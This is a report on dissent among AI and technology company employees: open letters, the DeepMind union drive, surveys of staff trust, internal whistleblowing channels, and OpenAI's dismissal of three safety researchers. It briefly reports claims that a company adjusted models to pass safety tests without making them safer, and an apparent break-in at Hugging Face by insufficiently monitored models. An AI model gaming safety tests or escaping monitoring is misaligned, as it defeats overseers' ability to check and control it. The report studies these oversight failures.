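The protest and the reporting led Microsoft to withdraw only particular services, and it kept its other business with the Israeli military. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, well before the cut-off, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). There is little sign that the protest and the reporting reduced the surveillance.

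### Jobs, layoffs and monitoring at work

In late November 2025, the staff group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published an open letter warning that the company's "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach" to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the earth. The signatories accused Amazon of abandoning its climate goals to build AI, making employees use it while planning to replace them, and helping to build a more militarised surveillance state. They asked for "ethical AI working groups" that would give ordinary employees a say in how the company uses AI, according to LeadDev's *Amazon employees demand a voice in AI decisions amid layoff fears* (2025).

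By 1 December, 1,039 people had signed the letter, from warehouse workers to engineers who build AI systems (Kanchwala, 2025, *Warp-Speed AI Approach Will Do Staggering Damage To Jobs & Earth*). Amazon employed about 1.53 million people (Fortune, 2025), so fewer than one in 1,000 had signed. The signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some feared reprisals, but their anonymity also made the letter easier for managers to dismiss.

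Amazon had announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts that October. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the reason was the company's culture, not AI, at least for the moment. Two months after the letter, Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts.

Some workers distrust their employer because they believe executives who say that AI will do their work, and they expect to lose out. Others think the executives are not telling the truth. One of the Amazon organisers told WIRED that companies use AI "as a cover to lay people off" and spend the savings on data centres, according to Briefly's *Amazon Workers Issue Warning About Company's 'All-Costs-Justified' Approach to AI Development*. A company could answer this second suspicion by showing which tasks its AI had taken over. If the remaining staff work longer hours, or the company soon hires lower-paid people for the same jobs, AI was probably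 not the real reason for the layoffs.

Job security may unite more technology workers than military ethics does. In July 2026, when Google's parent company Alphabet was worth $4.3 trillion, more than 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection against layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. Several times as many workers signed that petition as had asked Pichai in April to refuse classified work. Layoffs can worry even engineers who have never thought about military uses of technology. However, the petitions do not measure how strongly people feel, and signing one about layoffs is less likely to look disloyal.

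Monitoring creates a similar conflict. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) attributes growing interest in unions among employees at Meta, Google and Microsoft partly to layoffs and increased surveillance of workers. A company might record how its engineers use their computers, train an AI agent on the recordings, and promise that managers will never use them to rate or dismiss anyone. The engineers could not check this, and the better they worked, the more they would teach a system that may replace them. They would have to trust the company's goodwill towards them personally, which is hard to do during a round of layoffs. Whatever the company's intentions, such recordings could also discourage people from writing down safety concerns.

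### The union at Google DeepMind

In May 2026 staff at Google DeepMind's London office began a campaign for what would be the first recognised union at a frontier AI company. They asked Google to recognise two existing unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Their demands were unusual for a union:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the pledge not to build AI for weapons or abusive surveillance
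- an independent ethics body
- an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds

In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98% backed the bid to unionize, according to the union. The wider staff did not vote (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), so the figure is weak evidence of what a typical DeepMind employee wants.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to meet them through Acas, a public mediation service (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind the company. John Chadfield of the CWU said that management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind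 said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The staff had not yet voted at the start of December.

Winning recognition might not give the staff much say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that Google DeepMind argues the unions could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday. British law partly supports this argument, because a union recognised through the compulsory procedure can insist on negotiating pay, hours and holiday but needs the employer's agreement to discuss anything else. The staff would therefore have to pressure Google into agreeing to the ethics body and the right to refuse work.

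DeepMind's employees may have bargaining power. According to Steinhorn, whose account is sympathetic to the organisers, the company's researchers are hard to replace and it has not laid anyone off in years. The employees she interviewed want to organise now, before automation weakens their position. Unions also have a new legal right of access to British workplaces, which led Google to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its offices (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

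In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers in other jobs. American Google employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Google does not recognise the union for bargaining, although the union has negotiated agreements for Google's contractors, according to Traeai.

### Why some protests worked

Google's staff got most of what they wanted in 2018 and almost nothing in April 2026, although both letters concerned a Pentagon contract. Giving in to staff had become riskier for the company. In 2018 Google could let a contract expire and lose only one customer's goodwill. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic had been labeled a "supply chain risk", which showed what might happen to a company that refused. Turner notes that a judge called the label "classic illegal First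 Amendment retaliation", but that ruling, in late March, was only preliminary, and the case was still open when Google signed a month later.

Employees had also lost bargaining power. A former Google employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry, and that Google had responded to the 2018 revolt by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Fewer people signed the 2026 letter, perhaps partly because some had never heard of it.

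The protests that achieved something had outside help and asked for something the company could grant without changing its whole strategy. Microsoft acted after a newspaper produced evidence that a customer was breaking Microsoft's rules, and OpenAI faced a boycott. The Amazon letter had no such help, and it covered the climate, jobs and surveillance together. Meeting all its demands would have meant slowing Amazon's largest investment.

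Resigning freed Liguori to publish DeepMind's employment contract, which barred researchers from criticising the company for life, and the company is now considering amending the clause, Steinhorn reports. But she had been active in the union campaign, and by leaving she gave up her vote in the ballot. Turner's idea that one indispensable person could stop a contract remains untested, because there is no public evidence that Dean ever threatened to leave over it. Dean left in August to found a company, and has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon.

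Employees can organize an open letter quickly, and it shows hesitant colleagues that they are not alone. Managers can often wait it out, but customers may take it more seriously. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had abandoned Maven, and the court brief that Google researchers signed in support of Anthropic added to their doubts. The Maven protest no longer restrained Google, but it was still affecting the company's reputation with the Pentagon eight years later.

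Unions are much slower. DeepMind's staff needed six months just to get from their first request to the arbitration committee. But the terms a union negotiates could last longer. Google wrote its weapons pledge alone and could delete it by editing a web page. A right to refuse military work would be harder to remove if it were part of each researcher's employment contract.

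## How many employees distrust their leaders

Resignations and open letters show that some employees distrust the people who run AI companies, but they are a poor guide to how many do. A count of signatures leaves out people who agreed but were afraid to sign, and it includes people who signed for other reasons, as some OpenAI staff did when they demanded Altman's return in 2023. Estimating the share who distrust their leaders requires surveying a representative sample of employees. Most surveys of people who work on AI have either covered a different group or asked about something other than trust.

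### Silence in meetings

In a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

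The question was so broad that the 82% could include both someone who doubted an accuracy figure on a sales slide but said nothing and someone who kept quiet about a dangerous model.

Silence is also different from distrust, since an engineer who trusts the chief executive may still fear a bad-tempered team manager. Nearly one in four of Movchan's respondents said their company overstated what its AI could do, which is closer to doubting its integrity. If the same people answered both questions, more than half had stayed silent but did not say their company exaggerated.

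According to Mousicos, 72% would also support a pause in developing AI capabilities. This figure does not measure distrust either, because Altman and Amodei have themselves called for a slowdown, and an employee might support one out of loyalty to them.

Applying these results to frontier AI companies would require knowing how many people answered, how Movchan found them and whom it counted as an AI worker. A loose definition would include researchers at Google DeepMind, developers who add chatbots to insurers' websites, and people who produce and check training data for contractors. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 of these data workers in the United States and found that 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Their grievances are serious, but they are unlikely to know whether a company rushed its safety tests. The fear of losing equity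 suggests that many of Movchan's respondents held shares, but employees of many ordinary start-ups also hold shares.

Marketing agencies often publish surveys to get press coverage, and dramatic results get more. This is a good reason to ask for the questionnaire, though it does not show that anyone answered falsely. The results also appeared in late October 2026, after the resignations of Coxon and Robinson had put such fears in the news, and the same questions might have produced lower figures in the spring.

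### What AI researchers think of technology companies

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries.

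That question comes close to measuring employees' distrust of their leaders, but the researchers rating the industry worked in many different places, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. The low score for Facebook, now Meta, is also a reason not to quote one figure for all AI companies, since an average would hide how Facebook differed from its competitors.

In a much larger survey by University College London, few AI specialists mentioned concerns about companies or concentrated power, though this does not necessarily mean that distrust is rare. The researchers asked specialists in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and classified 3,718 written answers. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.2% mentioned development driven by profit, 2.1% criticised large technology companies and 3.9% mentioned concentrated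 power. Together, these concerns appeared in at most about 9% of answers. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, with similar proportions in industry and academia.

These percentages are low partly because respondents named only their greatest worry. An engineer who thinks the chief executive is a liar may still worry more about criminals using AI, and would be counted under "malicious use", the most common answer at 10.6%. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers, but it was not designed to measure whether they trust their own bosses.

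### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The four key findings in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) concern what AI will be able to do, how much time it saves, how much of people's own work it will take over, and unemployment. None concerns trust in Anthropic's leaders.

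Employees' optimism about the technology doesn't show that they trust their leaders. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but rapid progress was one of the things that frightened Coxon.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so the respondents were only about a quarter of the staff. The share was probably somewhat higher in August, when the company was smaller.

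In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asks staff how much of their work they expect to be able to delegate fully to Claude in 12 months. In an earlier survey, Anthropic reported that employees used Claude in 60% of their work and felt 50% more productive.

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. Anthropic could ask its employees the same question and publish the results, but some staff would hesitate to answer their employer honestly.

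### What interviews can add

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department on the national security risks of advanced AI. Its researchers had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*). One person described a lax approach to safety at a company that did not want to slow down. Another worried that their company had no adequate way to contain AGI, which it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices judged that the company was adjusting its models to pass safety tests without making them safer.

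The report did not identify these people or their companies, so nobody could check the accusations or answer them. The interviews also do not show how common such worries were, because people with worries had much more reason to talk to Gladstone than contented colleagues did. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said it had become "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe.

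The interviews better explain why people keep quiet. According to Harris, many thought that blowing the whistle publicly would probably lose them their influence over key decisions. A researcher may stay silent about one risky launch to have a say in the next. A survey that offers only selfish reasons for silence, such as fear for one's shares or career, would miss this.

More recently, three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic said it remained true to its vision. The five were informed enough to describe a change in culture, but they are too few to establish what 5,000 employees think of it. The same article quotes Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.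 People who left OpenAI over safety tend to know others who share their fears, so Adler's acquaintances are probably not typical of the field.

### Who chooses to answer

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom distrust its leaders. A campaign group emails all 1,000 a link to a survey about broken safety promises. The distrustful employees are more motivated to respond, so 30% of them reply (60 people), compared with 5% of the other 800 (40 people). Of the 100 replies, 60 express distrust, so the survey suggests a rate of 60% when the true rate is 20%.

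The size of the error depends on how much more likely one group is to respond. In this example, distrustful employees are six times as likely as the others to respond (30% divided by 5%). The true odds of distrust are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by six gives odds of 6 to 4 among the replies, so 60% of respondents are distrustful.

A larger survey would look more authoritative, but its result would be just as wrong. If the company had 10,000 employees and the same response rates, the group would receive 1,000 replies, and 600 of them, still 60%, would express distrust.

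The same arithmetic shows how uncertain a figure like Movchan's could be. If people who had kept quiet about a concern were six times as likely as others to answer, a true share of about 43% would appear as 82%. There is no evidence that the imbalance was this large, or that there was one, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how the agency recruited its respondents.

Fear of being identified can instead make distrust look less common than it is. Suppose the same company runs the survey itself and asks staff to log in with their work accounts. Only 10 of the 200 distrustful employees respond (5%), compared with 240 of the other 800 (30%). Distrust then appears to be 4%. If half of those 10 say they trust the leadership out of caution, it falls to 2%.

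The same workforce could therefore produce a headline figure of 60% or 2% without any employee changing their mind. Leaving names off the form does not always remove employees' fear of being identified, because a survey that asks for their team, seniority and start date may identify them anyway. In a safety team of six, for example, only one senior researcher may have joined in 2023.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

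The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that works for better protection of AI employees who raise concerns. It designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions, which the university's ethics board approved, cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them.

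AIWI takes several steps to protect respondents' anonymity. It does not record IP addresses, makes every question optional, including the one about employer, and advises people to use a personal device on a private network. To keep out impostors, it recruits through channels that give some indication of who is answering, asks trivial questions that only people inside these companies could answer, and then removes contradictory responses.

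Protecting respondents' anonymity conflicts with detecting fake responses. On its survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also explains that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to detect fakes. The monitoring may be harmless, but a frightened employee who notices the contradiction might close the page. Strict anonymity also makes it hard to stop a determined person from answering several times.

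AIWI's planned report on the survey could show which obstacles employees meet when they try to raise a concern and whether they know where to take one. It could not show what share of staff distrust their leaders, because people with a concern have more reason to volunteer for the survey. This self-selection matters less for findings about raising concerns. If 30 people independently describe the same fault in a reporting channel, the company should examine it even if thousands of others have never used the channel. AIWI also says it will not compare or rank companies, so the report probably won't show whether distrust is worse at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

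### A survey that could settle the matter

Independent researchers would need each company's full staff list to sample employees at random instead of relying on volunteers. They might choose 1,000 people at each large company, including extra safety researchers because there are few of them. They would report results separately for safety researchers, other technical staff and everyone else. They should also contact people who left in the past two years, because those who distrusted the leaders most may already have resigned. The company would give staff paid time to respond but would never learn who had done so.

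The questions should name a person and describe something that person might do. Employees could say how far they agree with statements such as these:

- The chief executive understands the main risks of our models.
- The chief executive would delay a launch if the safety team needed more time.
- The chief executive would tell the board about a bad test result before a launch.
- The company would protect me if I reported a serious safety problem.

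These statements separate doubts about ability from doubts about integrity and benevolence. Respondents also need a neutral option, and a "don't know" option if they have no opinion. A separate question should ask whether they have kept a safety concern to themselves in the past 12 months. Small differences in wording matter. For example, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that researchers overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to military logistics.

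For the most sensitive question, the researchers could protect respondents by having each person toss a coin in private. On heads they answer "yes" whatever they think, and on tails they answer truthfully whether they distrust the chief executive. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" was sincere, but the researchers can still estimate the total. If 200 of 1,000 respondents are distrustful, about 500 will say "yes" because the coin landed heads, and about 100 of the other 500 will say "yes" because they mean it. The researchers subtract 500 from the 600 and double the result to get 200. This method is less precise than asking directly, and with 1,000 respondents it raises the margin of error from about two and a half percentage points to about six.

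A high response rate matters more than this loss of precision. If a quarter of the chosen employees reply and 20% of them express distrust, the true share could be anywhere from 5%, if everyone who did not reply trusts the leaders, to 80%, if none of them do. If 80% reply with the same result, the range narrows to between 16% and 36%. The researchers could narrow it further by randomly picking some of the people who did not reply and working hard to persuade them to talk.

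Money for the survey should come from more than one side. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about existential risk, received funding from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers who had supported campaigns on the subject. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some researchers suggested that this might have influenced how the group framed its questions. A survey of trust in AI leaders would face the same suspicion if either the companies or their critics paid for it alone. Both could fund a university to run the survey, agree on the questions in advance, and give up any right to block publication.

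If a company refused to share its staff list, the researchers would have to assemble one from published papers and professional networking sites, which would miss many people outside research. With the companies' cooperation, they could repeat the survey every six months to see whether trust rises after a company cancels a launch for safety reasons and falls after a secret contract is revealed.

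## Whether internal channels for raising concerns work

An employee who distrusts the chief executive may still report a danger internally if the report goes to somebody the chief executive does not control. The large AI companies all say they have a policy for handling such reports, but the process can fail at many points between an employee noticing a problem and somebody fixing it.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company finds that the company's system for monitoring new models misses about a tenth of the tests in which a model can use the internet. The company plans to launch one of these models in three weeks.

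### Noticing and reporting

To notice the gap, the engineer has to know which tests the monitor covers and which give the model internet access. AI companies restrict access to sensitive work, so one team may know the first fact and another team the second, without either seeing a problem. An engineer who does see the gap may assume it is an ordinary bug that a colleague is already fixing.

An employee with a concern needs to know where to report it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. Many did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, according to *AI Companies*, the page for AIWI's campaign to make companies publish their policies. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training. At such a company, an employee could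 not take the training to learn how to report a manager without that manager finding out.

Some employees know the procedure for raising a concern but stay quiet out of fear. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". An anonymous form may not help much if the concern is, for example, a gap in monitoring that only four people know about, because managers could guess who reported it.

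Companies also have new ways to trace a source. AIWI lists a case from February 2026 in which OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press. An engineer who reports a concern internally through an anonymous form has only the company's promise that nobody will use the same method to identify them.

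### Triage and investigation

Whoever receives an employee's report has to decide whether it counts as a whistleblowing concern and who should examine it. Mistakes in this triage can end the matter early. If the company's policy covers only lawbreaking, a report about a gap in monitoring may not qualify. A human resources officer may also mistake a technical warning for a quarrel between colleagues.

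Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about protecting the company's models from espionage, especially by China. By his account, which Mowshowitz relates in *OpenAI #8*, human resources told him that this worry was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, officially over a leak. This is one side of a dispute, but if he is right, OpenAI treated a report to its own directors as misconduct.

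OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025. If the unmonitored model later broke into a hospital's computers, the engineer's report would be evidence that the company had known about the gap. A lawyer who expects to fight that case has a reason to keep the written record short, because the lawyer represents the company and not the engineer. The company's interests and the engineer's do not always conflict, since fixing the gap quickly would also protect the company from lawsuits.

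Hiring an outside law firm solves only part of the problem, because the company chooses and pays the firm. Staff may also see only the company's summary of the firm's findings, as happened with WilmerHale's inquiry into Altman's dismissal.

Investigators need enough technical skill to read the monitoring logs, enough authority to question senior managers, and the ability to work quickly. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, sent companies a questionnaire about their whistleblowing policies. The strictest timetable among the answer options allowed 90 days to reach a final outcome. That is reasonable for an accusation of fraud, but it may be too slow for a concern about a model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so an investigation could meet its deadline and still end after the company had replaced the model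 in question. For a concern about a particular launch, the company would have to finish the investigation before the launch or delay the launch.

### Decision, feedback and appeal

OpenAI's executives apparently heard a warning much like the engineer's and did not act on it. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees told them the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Twenty US House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to Altman on 29 October 2026, citing The New York Times, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

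On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the break-in through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI improved these monitors after the break-in, so the replay does not prove that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have caught it, but it does suggest that they had found a weakness worth fixing. Nothing in the account suggests that the employees lacked a way to reach the executives, but they needed someone with the power to delay a release.

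Staff concerns sometimes change decisions at OpenAI. The researchers whose warnings helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra raised them during ordinary work, without using a hotline. A formal channel matters most when managers have already refused to act on a concern.

When an engineer reports a gap in testing, the company should tell them, after it decides what to do, whether it confirmed the gap and what it changed. An engineer who hears nothing will probably assume that nobody looked, and may tell colleagues not to bother reporting concerns. Feedback also helps when the concern is mistaken. The company might explain that a separate system covers the missing tests, and the engineer could check.

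An engineer who still disagrees needs to be able to appeal to people who did not make the original decision. At OpenAI, the obvious body to appeal to is the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. If the appeal fails too, the engineer can only accept the decision, resign or go outside the company.

### What the companies' policies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over its restrictive agreements with staff. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish one. The table below compares what four companies told the Future of Life Institute in 2025, and its last row gives AIWI's ratings. Companies may have changed their policies since then.

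| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Not when it answered | Code of conduct public, other policies internal | No |
| Which concerns does it cover? | Lawbreaking, breaches of the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to weaken safety | The same, plus misleading outsiders about AI | The same as Anthropic | Lawbreaking only |
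| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but with no technical protection specified |
| Does it protect disclosure outside the company? | Yes, but see below | Yes | Yes | Only to a regulator |
| What does it spell out about retaliation? | Penalties for those who retaliate | Penalties and a procedure for investigating complaints | Penalties and a procedure for investigating complaints | Neither |
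| Does the company publish outcomes? | No | No | No | No |

Meta did not answer the questionnaire. According to AIWI, Meta discloses that it has a policy but publishes neither the policy nor the outcomes of reports. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish AI whistleblowing policies.

xAI's policy is the narrowest. The engineer who found the gap in monitoring could not rely on it unless the gap also broke a law. All four companies said that they protect people who report in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

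OpenAI chose the option for broad protection when answering a question about outside disclosure that mentioned regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. But it added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to any "agency charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". An employee who spoke to a journalist or an outside safety researcher would be unwise to rely on that policy for protection.

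The companies also differ in whom they protect and who receives reports. Two told the institute that they protect former employees, academic partners and suppliers as well as current staff, while another listed only current employees and contractors. One company's list of recipients included its legal and human resources departments and public authorities, but nobody on its board. Two companies set no deadline even for acknowledging a report. A third promised to acknowledge reports within seven days and to let employees go to a regulator or another outside party if it missed its deadlines.

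None of the four promised specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement, for employees who suffer retaliation. Punishing the manager responsible may deter other managers from retaliating, but it does not restore what the employee lost, such as shares.

The companies gave these answers themselves, and there are reasons to doubt some of them. All four said their investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval, including OpenAI, whose channel Transformer criticised for running through the legal team. Google DeepMind chose some of the most favourable options, but AIWI notes that Google ranked in the bottom three when researchers in the Netherlands assessed the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies. That ranking covered Google as a whole and may not describe DeepMind. AIWI's later summary, *AI labs’ internal channels*, also reports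 that seven AI companies differ widely in the scope of their channels, their protection against retaliation and the independence of their reviews.

### Publishing what happens to reports

Outsiders could judge these systems better if companies published how many reports they received, how many they confirmed and what happened to the people who made them. AIWI is campaigning for companies to publish their policies first and then this kind of evidence. None of the six AI companies it rates publishes outcomes. By contrast, in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

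One AI company answered the campaign with a letter from its lawyers demanding that AIWI stop. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer about the letter but would not name the company, because he was still trying to work with it.

A company with no internal reports may be very safe, or its staff may be afraid to report problems. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines. The study does not show that reporting caused the difference, since better-run companies may simply receive more reports. It is still a good reason not to praise a company for receiving few reports.

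AIWI has also collected 22 cases in which insiders at AI and large technology companies raised concerns. The six people it names include Kokotajlo, who refused OpenAI's exit agreement, and Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research on the harm its products caused. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and AIWI found that some change at the company followed in every case. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to explain its plans for a censored search engine in China before he resigned. His public campaign helped end the project.

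People who succeeded in raising concerns often suffered for it. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still out of work when AIWI published his story.

Anonymous sources brought the other 16 cases to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. In one of the OpenAI cases, insiders said the company had cut testing time for its flagship models from months to days.

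The collection cannot show how often internal channels fail. AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70, using public sources, and did not ask the companies to corroborate them. Public sources rarely cover faults that a company quietly fixed after an internal report, so most successes go uncounted. The cases do show that going public is usually a last resort. In the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their organisation. A company that wants fewer leaks therefore benefits from running an internal channel that works.

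### When speaking up is worth the risk

The engineer's choice can be written as a simple rule. Report the gap if

*p* × *B* > *r* × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the report leads to a fix, *B* is the good the fix would do, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is what retaliation would cost the engineer. Both sides need the same unit, so suppose that the engineer would give up $200,000 of their own money to see the gap closed. Losing the job and the unvested shares would cost $1 million.

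If the engineer sees a 30% chance of being heard and a 10% chance of retaliation, the expected benefit is $60,000 and the expected cost is $100,000. The engineer stays silent, even though retaliation is unlikely. Any one of four reforms could change that:

| Reform | What it changes | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Independent technical experts investigate | *p* rises from 30% to 60% | $120,000 | $100,000 |
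| The company must decide before the launch | *B* rises from $200,000 to $400,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Secure anonymous reporting | *r* falls from 10% to 5% | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Staff who report keep half of what they would lose | *C* falls from $1 million to $500,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |

A reform can affect more than one term in the calculation. If investigators cannot question an anonymous engineer, the chance of a fix might fall from 30% to 20%. The expected benefit would then be only $40,000, and the engineer would still stay silent. A system that lets investigators exchange messages with an anonymous source avoids much of this loss.

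Employees may also be less likely to report a safety gap when their colleagues know about it. If ten people know, each may expect somebody else to report it, so their own report seems less useful but carries the same risk to them. All ten could be acting sensibly, and the gap would still go unreported.

The public has far more at stake than the engineer. If the gap could lead to $100 million in damage, a 30% chance of preventing it is worth $30 million to everyone else, while the expected cost to the engineer is $100,000. A company or a public fund could cover that cost cheaply. Some people will report the gap regardless of this calculation because they think it is their duty, but a safety system should not depend on having such a person on the right team.

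Employees also have to guess *p* and *r*. Published outcomes would give them some evidence for those guesses. Otherwise, they will learn mainly from what happens to colleagues they know.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

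OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations, but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It described its investigation as thorough and the policies as clear (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

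After they had been punished, the researchers in effect appealed by giving their side in a letter on 8 October to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Each of them described a different reason for dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on. Korbak said he had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

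Balesni had been working on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a critical commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

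Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

### What they reportedly shared

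According to the first reports, summarised in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Later coverage in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) specified that OpenAI reportedly suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal.

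Constantin names the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

An employee's use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of what they wrote, because many people use them for privacy and a careful security researcher might do so by habit. But if an employee discusses sensitive work in them, the company cannot confirm that the conversation was harmless.

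The three deny being the source for an article that The Information published on 1 September. The article was about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which raised concerns that such models would be harder to monitor. The three say it damaged their own efforts to agree limits between companies. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo written for the board, but they wrote that OpenAI never put this allegation to them, so they had no chance to answer it.

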